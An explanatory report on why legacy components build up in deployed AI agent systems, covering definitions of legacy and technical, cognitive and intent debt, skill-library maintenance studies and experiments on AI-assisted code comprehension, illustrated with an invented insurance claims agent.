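# Legacy components in deployed AI agent systems: why they accumulate, what they risk and when to retire them

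## What counts as a legacy component in an agent system

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. An agent handling a customer's letter might look up a contract, read it, request a second document and then send a reply or a payment. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the people behind 86 agents in production or pilot use. They found agents in use in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. One team's agents prepare insurance approvals for clinicians, and another's help engineers sort through faults.

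An agent system is one or more agents together with everything they need to run. A component is any part of the system that somebody can add, change or remove separately. Engineers call a component "legacy" when it stays in service after the people who understood it have moved on. The term has several conflicting definitions, and an organisation's choice among them determines which parts of its agents it worries about.

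### The parts, and one request through them

The model generates the text that directs the rest of the system. Most organisations rent it; 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed-source models. The system also includes the prompt (instructions sent with every request), the tools (functions the agent may call), a memory store that keeps notes between sessions, credentials for other systems, and the code connecting all of these. Some systems add skills (stored instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a certain kind of task). *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) also counts the evaluation and safety layers and the routes for escalating a case to a human as components.

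In an invented example, an engineer at an insurer built an agent in early 2024 to settle small household claims. She pinned it to a model version, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which the insurer rents through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from many companies. Her prompt has since grown to 300 lines. The agent has 14 tools, including a policy look-up, a damage estimate and a payment tool. It also has a memory store of notes on past claims. It runs under a service account, a login for a program instead of a person, which can read policies and release payments of up to £2,000. The engineer left in 2025, but the agent still settles claims every day.

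The example uses Mixtral 8x7B because an agent of that age pinned to a leading laboratory's model would probably have stopped working by now. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists every model the company released in early 2024 as retired from its own platforms, the last of them in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, one GPT-4 version from that period was shut down in March 2026, and the other GPT models from the same months had a shutdown date of 23 October. Amazon Web Services' *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 30 March 2027 as Mixtral 8x7B's last day on Bedrock.

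A policyholder might write that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen floor. The connecting code combines her message with any notes on her from the memory store, the 300-line prompt and the descriptions of the 14 tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The model's output can name a tool to run, in a format set by the prompt. If it names the policy look-up, the connecting code runs the look-up under the service account, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Later outputs might name the damage-estimate tool and then the payment tool. When an output names no tool, the code sends it to the customer as the reply and saves a summary in the memory store.

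*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and shows that the text the model receives comes from several sources. Codex gets its tool definitions from its own program, OpenAI's servers and any outside servers the user has connected. It also ships with instructions written for particular models. OpenAI's server adds its own system message and sets the order of the opening items. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item the user can't read. So even an operator who wrote every line of their own prompt would know only part of what the model receives, and other people decide when the rest changes.

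### Age, support and the ability to change

The textbook meaning of "legacy" starts from age. Open University's *Approaches to software development* describes legacy systems as typically old and large, written with outdated techniques in old programming languages. It adds that they survive because people have little reason to replace software that still meets its users' needs. That reason applies well to agents, but the age criterion doesn't, because the insurer's agent is very old by the standards of hosted models and almost new by those of insurance software.

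Suppliers use "legacy" for a stage of support, but they disagree about which stage. Anthropic calls a model legacy when it no longer receives updates and might be deprecated later. Deprecation is a separate step, in which Anthropic announces the model's withdrawal and sets a retirement date. On Bedrock, a legacy model is already being withdrawn, with at least six months left to run. For example, Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and set its retirement for 30 November, while on Bedrock the same model became "Legacy" on 8 October and AWS will keep it running in most regions until April 2027. OpenAI used "legacy" much as Anthropic does until at least the summer of 2026, but by November it had cut its list of states to active, deprecated and shutdown. A supplier's label helps customers plan a migration but doesn't indicate whether they are able to carry it out.

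The oldest of the competing meanings concerns whether people can still manage and change a system. Bennett (1995), in *Legacy systems*, informally defined legacy systems as large systems that "we don't know how to cope with" but that are vital to the organisation. Feathers (2002), in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, defined legacy code by its lack of tests, without which a programmer can't tell whether a change has made things better or worse. He wrote that the age of code "has nothing to do with it" and that people were writing legacy code at that very moment. In the book of the same name that grew out of this paper, Feathers (2004) shortened the definition to "code without tests" and acknowledged that he had been criticised for it.

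Some of the criticism is fair. A SICPers blog post, also titled *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, amends the definition to code with insufficient tests, and raises the question of whether someone making a change can be confident of discovering its effects. *Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code*, by the programmer who wrote the Rhino Mocks testing library, goes further. There is good reason to agree with it, because a test can establish that the insurer's agent still refuses claims for garden sheds, but if nobody remembers why it refuses them, the test doesn't help anyone decide whether it should.

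These arguments lead to a definition with two conditions. A legacy component is one that the organisation still relies on and that the people responsible for it can neither change nor remove with confidence. A component that staff could switch off tomorrow without losing anything they need isn't legacy, however hard it is to understand. Tests are the best evidence of confidence, but they aren't part of the definition.

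Testing an agent is harder to define than testing ordinary code. Feathers's method for untested code was to record its current behavior, treat that as correct, and look for any difference after a change. But as Hydari and colleagues point out, an agent can respond to the same input with a different plan and different tool calls, so a difference alone doesn't prove that the change caused it. The insurer would need to run each version of the agent many times on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of test claims, and compare success rates. If the agent gets the right result in 96 of 100 runs before a prompt edit and 93 of 100 after it, the gap could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 96% to 93% at the usual 5% significance threshold, the insurer would need about 900 runs of each version.

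Feathers also advised finding a narrow interface that every effect of a change must pass through, and testing there. For the insurer, the agent's payments and outgoing letters are a decent candidate, because a clumsy sentence in the prompt harms a customer only when it alters one of those. The memory store makes these tests slightly less reliable, because a bad note written today can distort a claim next month, after the test has passed.

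Pan and colleagues report that 75% of teams do without formal benchmarks and rely on expert feedback or on A/B testing, in which different users get different versions. An expert who checks every output is also a kind of test, and 74% of the surveyed systems depend mainly on human evaluation. It would therefore be too harsh to apply the definition "code without tests" strictly, which would make a large share of deployed agents legacy from their first day. But a team that relies on an expert for confidence in its system loses that confidence when the expert leaves.

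### Four cases

The definitions come apart on components that are old but well kept, or new but opaque.

| Component | Is it old? | Has its supplier ended support, or announced the end? | Relied on, with no confident way to change or remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house mail classifier from 2018 with good tests | Yes | No | No |
| Month-old agent, written by AI, that nobody has read | No | No | Yes, once the old way of working has gone |
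| Pinned hosted model with a shutdown date | Often not | Yes | Depends on the team |
| Open-weight model running offline, with no updates | Usually | Yes | Not if the team can rebuild the set-up and test a substitute |

Suppose the classifier sorts the insurer's post into motor, home and travel claims. The team has the training data and several thousand labelled letters to test against, and it retrains the classifier every year. An inventory by age would rank the classifier first for replacement, but replacing it would waste money.

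The month-old agent is the opposite case, and an inventory based on age or support would miss it. An AI system wrote its code in an afternoon and could rewrite it just as quickly, but somebody at the insurer must still decide whether the new version treats customers as the old one did. A person who has read neither version and has no evaluation set can't tell. (This gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand is its cognitive debt.) Removing the agent is the better option here. The insurer can turn it off as long as the clerks who used to do the job are still around and know how to do it. Once they have been reassigned, the agent becomes legacy even if its code hasn't changed.

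Whether a pinned model counts as legacy depends on the customer, even though models are where defining legacy by support seems most natural. Customers can't alter a hosted model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, but they can change which model they call. OpenAI advises running representative requests through the old and new models and comparing outputs, speed and cost before switching. A team that does this routinely can replace a deprecated model with a few weeks of work. But one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep legacy models running beside the updates, because its prompts and evaluations depended on the behaviour of particular models and newer models broke its workflows.

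The supplier's lack of interest in the offline model matters less than it seems to, because the model is open-weight. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, and no supplier can switch off a copy on the insurer's own machine. The weights don't decay either. The weak points are the hardware and the software that loads the model. If only one server in the building can run the model and nobody knows how to set up another, the model counts as a legacy component.

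Whether a team can confidently change a component is therefore a better test of legacy status than age or support, mainly because it shows what the organisation can do next. But confidence is harder to check than age or a shutdown date, which anyone can look up, and an overconfident team would leave its worst component off the list. Asking when somebody last changed the component, and how they would have known if the change had broken something, is more reliable than asking whether the team feels able to change it.

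The definition also leaves out danger, so knowing that a component is legacy is a reason to check what it can do, but not much evidence of what the check will find. An agent can get worse even when its owners leave it alone, because a prompt that worked reliably may behave differently after the supplier updates the model or a safety policy. Hydari and colleagues call this dependency drift. Feathers thought legacy code did no harm by itself and became painful only when someone had to modify it, which was mostly right for the software he had in mind. A component that everyone understands perfectly can also have a security hole that no supplier will patch.

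Sometimes the legacy component is a combination of parts, which an inventory that lists the parts one by one will miss. The insurer's prompt and model are separate files on separate companies' machines, but the prompt's 300 lines are tuned to one model and may fail on another, so neither is safe to change alone. Hydari and colleagues describe a real insurance workflow in which agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another. The design was sound, but changing one step could mean validating the whole chain again.

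### Deprecated, orphaned and indebted

Three terms related to "legacy" have different meanings. A component is deprecated when its supplier has announced plans to withdraw it. An agent is orphaned when it still runs, or still holds valid credentials, but has no responsible owner. A component is indebted when it carries technical debt, which is the extra work that design shortcuts create later by making a system harder to change.

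Technical debt is the concept people most often confuse with legacy. Hydari and colleagues give the example of a prompt to which a team keeps adding local instructions ("be polite", "do not promise refunds") until nobody can edit it safely. The prompt has debt before that point, but only then becomes legacy. Almost every agent system has some debt. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) describes how 31 kinds of debt already known from AI systems could appear in agents, for example as inconsistent memory or fragile coordination. The paper draws on earlier literature, not inspection of running agents, so it shows where debt can arise but not how common it is. With so many kinds of debt, calling a component indebted doesn't show whether a team is stuck with it or merely dislikes it. A crude tool that a programmer wrote last week and can easily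 rewrite has debt but isn't legacy, whereas even a very well-made tool can be legacy if everyone who understood it has left.

The insurer's agent runs on a model that is deprecated in the ordinary sense, though AWS calls it "Legacy". The agent's prompt is indebted, and it is also legacy because nobody dares edit it. If no one took over the service account when the engineer left, the agent is orphaned too and still has its payment rights. Several of the 14 tools may be none of these. The policy look-up, for instance, is a short function that any staff programmer could read, test and replace in a day.

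## How unused and overlapping parts build up

To give the insurer's claims agent a fifteenth tool, a programmer can write it, run a few dozen claims that need it and check the results. Removing one of the existing 14 is harder because she needs to know everything that uses it. The prompt may name the tool in one line and rely on it in another without naming it. Components may also have users outside the agent. For example, an analyst in finance might have found the claim summaries in the memory store last year and used them to build the monthly payout forecast. Tests of the agent would not reveal that the forecast depends on those summaries. The analyst would be an undeclared consumer, which is a person or program that depends on a component's output without the component's owner knowing.

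Unused parts probably pile up mainly because it is easier to show that a new tool works than that an old one is no longer needed. When a new tool handles its test claims correctly, the programmer has good evidence that it works. If she removes an old tool and the tests still pass, she has learned only that the tool wasn't needed for those claims. Incentives add to the problem, because programmers get credit for adding tools but little thanks for removing them, and they get the blame if a removal breaks something.

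Logs of tool calls are less useful than they seem for identifying unused parts. If the agent needs a subsidence tool about once a year, at random times, a three-month log has a 78% chance of containing no calls to it. The log also doesn't record when the analyst reads the memory store directly. Even frequent calls don't prove that a part is worth keeping. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on changing skill libraries, cites a benchmark on which agents could use skills often without gaining much from them.

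Adding a part, like removing one, can affect the rest of the system. A fifteenth tool adds its description to every request, even for claims that have nothing to do with it, and the model might choose it when an older tool would be right. Testing the new tool on a few dozen claims chosen to exercise it wouldn't catch this. Such a test is easy to run but too lenient, and nobody has a complete test for removing a part.

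### From software debt to agent debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992, in a report on a portfolio management system called WyCash. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) summarise the idea in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*: shortcuts speed up delivery at first, the extra work they cause later is the interest, and cleaning up the design repays the principal.

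*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) extended the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning, where much of the debt lies in the connections between models, data and other software. Several of the problems it describes have close counterparts in agents.

Dead experimental code is what remains when a team tries out an alternative method behind a switch, ends the trial and leaves the branch in place. Leaving it there causes almost no trouble that week, but ten such switches allow 1,024 combinations of settings, and nobody tests them all. In an ordinary program, a dead branch does nothing until something switches it on, but an unused tool can affect an agent for as long as it stays connected. Suppose the insurer tried out two damage-estimate tools, chose one and never disconnected the other. The rejected tool's description still takes up space in every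 request, which costs money, and the model can still call it. An unused agent causes the same problems if it stays on the list of agents that another agent can hand work to. Tukur and colleagues suggest treating the computing and energy wasted by badly designed agent systems as a separate kind of debt.

Entanglement means that a team can't improve one part of a model's input in isolation, because the model combines all its inputs and changing one alters how much the others count. An agent's model also processes its whole input together, so adding a line about garden sheds can change the letter the agent writes about a burst pipe. Skills also become entangled with particular models. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) reports that developers often tailored skills to a single agent, such as Claude, and that much of the later maintenance was porting them to others, such as Codex.

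A correction cascade begins when a team trains a second model to correct the errors of one that is nearly right for a new purpose. A third might then correct the second. Improving the first model can make the final result worse, because the later models still correct errors that it no longer makes. Hydari and colleagues call the agent version a prompt cascade. The insurer's engineer might have noticed that the agent approved claims without photographs and added a line requiring them. The agent then asked customers for photographs of stolen bicycles, so she added an exception. A newer model might need neither line, but nobody can delete the first without working out what the exception would do on its own. Hydari and colleagues recommend moving some of these constraints out of the prompt and into ordinary checks. If the payment tool rejected claims that lacked the right evidence, a programmer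 could test that rule separately.

Undeclared consumers are likely to be more common with agents than with earlier models. To use a fraud score from a database, somebody usually has to write a program and learn what the number means, but any person or other agent can read an agent's claim summary.

Even when everyone knows who uses what, a chain of agents can be hard to change. In the chain of insurance agents from the previous section, each agent added delay and each handoff added a point of failure. Hydari and colleagues call this an "orchestration jungle", after the "pipeline jungles" of data-preparation steps that Sculley and colleagues described. Hydari and colleagues suggest that redesigning the chain to run the agents in parallel may cost less than another patch.

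### Debt as a stock

Hydari and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which debt is a stock, like the balance on a loan. They divide an agent system's debt into six components: context and prompts, tools, memory, orchestration, observability and governance, and dependence on the platform. A team gives each component a score between 0 (well controlled) and 1 (a severe obstacle to change). The score then changes from one period to the next:

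next score = (1 − φR) × current score + αXQ(1 − G) + ζVE

R is the team's cleanup effort, and φ converts that effort into a reduction in debt. X is the pressure for changes relative to how many the team can make cleanly. Q is the fraction of changes made as local patches, and G is the maturity of the team's governance, including its tests, version control and ownership. V is how much the platform is changing, and E is how exposed the workflow is to those changes. The constants α and ζ set how strongly each source adds to the debt, and the model keeps the result between 0 and 1.

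The formula multiplies X, Q and (1 − G), so a team that takes no shortcuts adds no debt of its own, even under heavy pressure. The platform term is outside that product, so a team that edits nothing can still go further into debt when its supplier changes the model. Hydari and colleagues combine the six scores in a weighted sum and can add terms for pairs of components, since a brittle prompt does more damage when the tools' input formats are also weak.

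They distinguish this debt from the "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of keeping an agent's variable behaviour within acceptable bounds. The tax includes monitoring, retries, human escalation, retesting after changes and the price of processing text. A well-built agent might give three people equivalent answers to the same question, yet make twice as many tool calls in one run as in another. That variation costs money even if the system has no debt. Contradictory instructions in the prompt are debt, and removing them might lower the tax without eliminating it.

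Managers can therefore misread a rising bill. Suppose the insurer spends £3,000 a month on checks, retries and escalations for 2,000 claims, or £1.50 a claim. If tidying the prompt cuts that to £1.10 on the same mix of claims, the prompt's debt was costing about 40p a claim. But if the cost had risen because customers were sending more complicated claims, tidying the prompt might have saved very little.

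When conditions stay constant, a debt score settles at the amount of new debt per period divided by φR, the share that the team clears each period, unless it reaches the cap first. The same arithmetic applies to a count of parts. If a team adds 4 parts a month and removes a share r of those it already has, the total stops growing at 4/r parts, where removals equal additions. The total therefore tends towards 400 parts if the team removes 1% a month, and 40 if it removes 10%.

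| Share the team removes each month | Parts after 2 years | Parts after 5 years | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 240 | No limit |
| 1% | 86 | 181 | 400 |
| 10% | 37 | 40 | 40 |

For the first two years, a team that removes 1% of its components a month has nearly as many as a team that removes none. The total takes decades to get close to 400, so a team could easily mistake slow growth for stability.

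Assuming that a team can keep removing the same share of its parts each month is optimistic. There are 780 possible pairs among 40 parts and 79,800 among 400, and although most pairs won't interact, the team has to find out which ones do. If it adds four parts a month and checking takes so long that it can remove only two, however many it has, the total keeps growing by two a month.

None of this establishes how much debt real agent systems carry. The taxonomies of agent debt, including the one by Tukur and colleagues, are largely conceptual, and Hydari and colleagues illustrate their equations with a simulated accounts-payable workflow. Their insurance case is a real system, but it is only one case, observed by one of the three researchers. They also cite empirical work linking debt in conventional software to repair costs, disruption and how long systems last. A team could still use the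 agent taxonomies as checklists for finding debt, and track its own scores over time.

### What skill libraries show

Skills are better measured, partly because developers publish them on GitHub with their edit histories. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers 84,200 skills and about 751,000 related commits (saved changes) from repositories active between September 2025 and April 2026. Most of the skills received little maintenance, and the frequent changes occurred in a small group of complex skills that depended on particular projects. Published skills in general are probably maintained even less, because the sample, drawn from 296,051 candidate files, included only skills with more than three commits.

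When developers did edit a skill, they mostly added to it or refined it, and rarely reorganised it. They also frequently cut duplicated instructions and unnecessary material. Trimming a skill is easier than removing a whole one, because an editor can read the surrounding text and see what a sentence does before deleting it.

*SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) shows how a skill file can bloat even when every edit passes a test. A small model attempted a series of training tasks. Whenever it failed, a stronger model attempted the same task, and an editing agent compared the two attempts and wrote a patch for the small model's skill file. The system kept the patch only if the small model then succeeded. The editing agent could normally look up why it had made earlier edits and which attempts had prompted them. When the researchers removed this history, the skill file for SpreadsheetBench,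 a set of spreadsheet tasks, grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, compared with 6 rules and 522 words when the agent had the history.

Some of the 50 rules were repairs for particular cells, such as P6:Q6. Each had fixed a real failure but was of little use on other spreadsheets. The small model solved 9.3% of the test tasks with no skill file, 14.6% with the long file and 24.3% with the short one.

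The number of rules doesn't fully explain the damage. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the edit history halved the score, from 54.8% to 27.4%, although the file had 5 rules instead of 4. The content of the rules must have mattered more than their number, unless chance played a large part (the researchers ran each evaluation once). In another case from the same experiment, a later edit weakened a rule for calculating tiered bonuses by replacing it with general advice about writing executable code. A team that tracks only the size of its library would miss this kind of harm.

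Agents can now write skills faster than people can review them, so the quality of those skills matters. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 84 tasks with no skills, with skills curated by people, and with skills the agent wrote for itself just before starting. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. Self-written skills lowered it by 1.3 points across the five combinations of agent and model tested in that condition. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.2, which lost 5.6 points. The other four lost an average of 0.3 points, though one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, gained 1.4.

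The result is therefore better evidence that self-written skills didn't help than that they did harm, and newer models may write better ones. The study also tested newly written skills, not old ones. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to "incorrect or overly specific heuristics". The original paper explains it somewhat differently, saying that some agents wrote vague or incomplete procedures and others didn't notice that they needed specialist knowledge. Later scores don't directly confirm or refute the 1.3-point figure, because the benchmark has changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used a newer set of 87 tasks and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with those from two earlier papers.

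Learning from failures can produce more useful skills. One of Shi and colleagues' variants used only the small model's own failed attempts, and it raised the average score across five benchmarks from 43.5% to 60.1%. It also produced 96 rules, the most of any variant. The full method produced 38 rules and scored 66.8%.

Even good skills become less useful when an agent has to find them among many others. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) first told agents to load all the curated skills for a task, then let them choose which to load, and then added other skills as distractions. Performance dropped substantially across these conditions, although the right skills were available in all three. In harder conditions, the agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. Li's survey also concludes that retrieval from an unstructured library can get worse as the library grows.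 An overlapping skill can therefore do harm even if its instructions are correct, because it makes the right skill harder to find.

Skills also go out of date when the software they describe changes. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tested whether agents could update them, using 105 releases of 57 software projects. Each agent received a set of skills for the old version and the official patch for the new one, and had to correct the obsolete lines without changing the rest. The median set had 92 obsolete lines. The six agents' average scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%.

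The 69.7% figure is an F1 score, not a success rate. It combines the share of obsolete lines that the agent changed with the share of its changed lines that were obsolete. For example, if 92 lines were obsolete and an agent changed 92 lines, 64 of them obsolete, it would score about 70%. It would leave 28 lines of outdated guidance in place and change 28 others that the patch had not made obsolete. The score is harsh in that it counts a harmless rewording as an error, but the test was easier than ordinary maintenance because the agents received the exact patch and an instruction to update the skills. In practice, an outdated skill usually still loads without warning, so nobody may think to ask for an update.

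Outdated skills change what agents do. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), four coding agents took a required action 23 percentage points more often, on average, with the updated version of a skill than with the old one. The researchers chose 80 tasks in which the new version added a rule naming a specific command, file or similar item, so a typical update would probably have a smaller effect.

Deleting doubtful skills more readily is also risky. In *SELM*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a skill which is useless for today's task may be essential for a later one, while a failed or redundant skill left in the library can still mislead the agent. Their system scores skills by the results of the tasks that used them, retires low scorers and accepts a revised library only if it does better on a separate set of tasks. It outperformed other methods in most of their tests. This result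 is encouraging for removal in general, but the method needs tasks that represent everything the library is for. The insurer could assemble a set of claims to test against, but that set would leave out the finance department's forecast.

### When debt is worth taking on

The case for accepting some debt is strong, especially early on. Many pilots never become permanent services, and careful work on an agent that the insurer abandons after three months is mostly wasted. Suppose a clean design takes ten extra days now, and shortcuts would require 25 days of repairs if the agent stayed in use. The shortcuts take less time on average as long as the chance of the agent staying in use is below 40%. The argument is stronger for prompts because hosted models are soon retired, and a team that perfects 300 lines for one model may have to rework them for its successor. Shipping early also shows the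 team which claims the agent actually receives, which it can use in a later redesign.

This calculation requires a reasonable estimate of how much work the repair will take. A borrower normally knows how much they owe, but an agent's owner may not know the size of the repair, because other people can add to it by building on the agent's output, and the supplier can add to it by changing the model. The person who took the shortcut may also have left by the time somebody has to fix it. Technical debt is therefore easiest to justify in a pilot whose output only its own team can see, since the team can count every use and switch the whole thing off. It's much harder to justify for an agent whose summaries are open to the rest of the company, even if the code and the prompt are the same.

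## How teams lose understanding of a system they run

When the insurer's engineer left, her colleagues kept the code, tools and prompt but could no longer ask her about them. Suppose she had once added a line to the prompt telling the agent to refuse claims for garden sheds, because the damage-estimate tool was pricing sheds as if they were houses. Her colleagues can read the line, but they don't know about the pricing fault, so they can't tell whether the agent still needs the line. They also don't know how the model turns the line into a refusal, but she couldn't have explained that either.

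### Model opacity and lost design knowledge

Model opacity means that nobody fully understands how a model's weights produce its output. Training adjusts billions of weights automatically, without an engineer choosing each one. Mistral, which trained Mixtral 8x7B, knows far more about the model than the insurer does, but it can't fully explain the model's behaviour either. Lost design knowledge, such as the reason for the shed rule, is different because somebody once had it.

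An interview before the engineer left could have saved that reason, but it would not have reduced model opacity. The insurer can only test how the model behaves or wait for researchers to get better at interpreting weights. A manager who calls the whole agent a black box might miss the difference between these two problems and not bother with records that would have taken a few minutes each.

Prompts are opaque in both ways. The engineer might have found by trial and error that the shed rule worked only near the top of the prompt, without knowing why its position mattered. Her trials are still worth recording, because they show which wordings failed and on which claims. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, skill files became less useful once the editing agent lost that kind of record.

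When AI writes the code, a team can also approve a design that none of its members reasoned through. Such a team never had the design knowledge, and it has as much trouble changing the system as a team that lost it.

### Why documents may not be enough

The classic account of design knowledge is Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

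Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. Group A provided the annotated program, extensive design notes and personal advice, but several of group B's major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. They relied instead on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A immediately spotted the problems and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

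According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside it, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to fit in a new demand. The documents don't fully support any of these abilities. The last depends on recognising which situations are alike, and Naur thought no set of written rules could capture that skill. If a customer claimed for a garden office, the engineer would have checked how the damage-estimate tool priced it, because she knew the shed rule was about pricing. A successor who has only the rule must guess whether a garden office counts as a shed.

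Naur described a program as dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. This description is close to the definition of a legacy component and fits the insurer's agent well. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone, and usually preferred to let a new team solve the problem from scratch.

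Naur's evidence for this is thin. Apart from the compiler, he described only one case, a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, whose fault-finders relied on years of experience and couldn't think of any extra documentation that would help them. The two cases show only that good documents can fail. Naur also accepted that a costly revival might produce a theory different from the original. That could be enough for the insurer, because its staff need to understand the agent well enough to change it safely, even if they don't think exactly as the engineer did.

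Some recent work rejects Naur's view more directly. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because coding agents remember nothing between sessions, a program's theory must be kept outside them, mainly in code that people can inspect and run. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) counters Naur with the idea that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively. These are reasons to write more down, especially when agents will maintain the system. But an agent's need for a written theory doesn't show that anyone can write all of it, and group B already had good documents.

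### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Naur was mainly concerned with what happens when a team breaks up, but a team can also lose its understanding while everyone is still there. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team building a product quickly with AI. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

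Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt by where they are found. Technical debt is in the code. Cognitive debt is in people, and grows as a team loses its shared understanding of the system. Intent debt is in the records, and consists of missing or outdated explanations of the system's purpose and the reasons for its design. In the insurer's prompt, the tangled instructions about photographs are technical debt. The team's inability to predict the effect of deleting one of them is cognitive debt, and the missing reason for the shed rule is intent debt.

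The debts can make each other worse. Without a record of intent, new staff misunderstand the system and make poor changes that leave the code harder to understand. The debts differ, however, in how long a team can wait before repairing them. A programmer can untangle the photograph instructions years later because they are all still in the file, but the reason for the shed rule may be lost by then. Storey therefore advises teams to record the intent behind a decision when they make it.

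She also argues that AI may reduce technical debt, by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two debts grow faster. A programmer who writes even messy code by hand has to form some idea of how it works, but can accept generated code without doing so. This is plausible, but one student team's experience isn't enough to establish it.

### What the experiments found

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested the idea on 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, wrote another with an AI chat tool and read only the description of a third. The tasks were to remove the final line break from a text, turn percentages into grades and calculate invoices, and the researchers varied which task went with which condition. The participants didn't yet know that they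 would be tested on their understanding.

Once the participant's two programs had passed a set of prepared tests, the experimenter planted four errors in each. The participant then searched for them without outside help, and for five errors in a ready-made solution to the third task.

| Program | Average time to write it | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching | Estimated search time per error found |
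|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

Participants finished searching their handwritten code for errors 20% faster and found 11% more of them, about 3.5 out of four instead of 3.2. The time per error found was 21.7% lower for handwritten code (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 1% to about 38%, so the effect could be substantial or almost nothing. The researchers didn't test the differences in search time and errors found separately for significance.

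The AI saved participants ten minutes of writing and added half a minute to their search for errors, which would be a large net saving if it had no other effects. Participants also understood their AI-assisted code far better than code they had never seen. But each program was a single method that a person could read in a few minutes, and participants searched for the errors soon after writing the code. They said they found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in their AI-assisted code. Memory of both would fade over a year, so we can't tell from the experiment how large the gap would be when somebody had to repair an old agent.

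The use of a chat tool is another limitation, because a coding agent leaves its user with less to do. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code and its purpose. Results from chat tools may therefore understate how much understanding people lose when they use agents, although both groups used AI.

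In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a related question: whether people learn a new tool when AI helps them use it. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and gave a random half an AI chat assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010), a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper and Anthropic's summary both give 17. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults, probably because the unassisted group had met more errors and had to fix them. More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the result isn't only about beginners.

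How people used the assistant may have mattered a lot. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the random assignment supports a causal claim about the average effect of AI, but the comparison between styles of use is only descriptive. The two who asked questions may have scored higher because they were more eager to learn.

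Other studies found no clear loss. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but their understanding didn't change significantly. A study this small could easily miss a moderate loss. The fixed order might also have hidden one, because the students had already spent half an hour in the same code before they used Copilot. A study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues summarise, also found no major difference overall, but participants who let the AI steer them did well only while they had it.

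Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that people understand code less well when they hand most of the work to AI, at least for the first hour. None of them followed a team for months or measured how well people understand a prompt, a memory store or a whole agent system.

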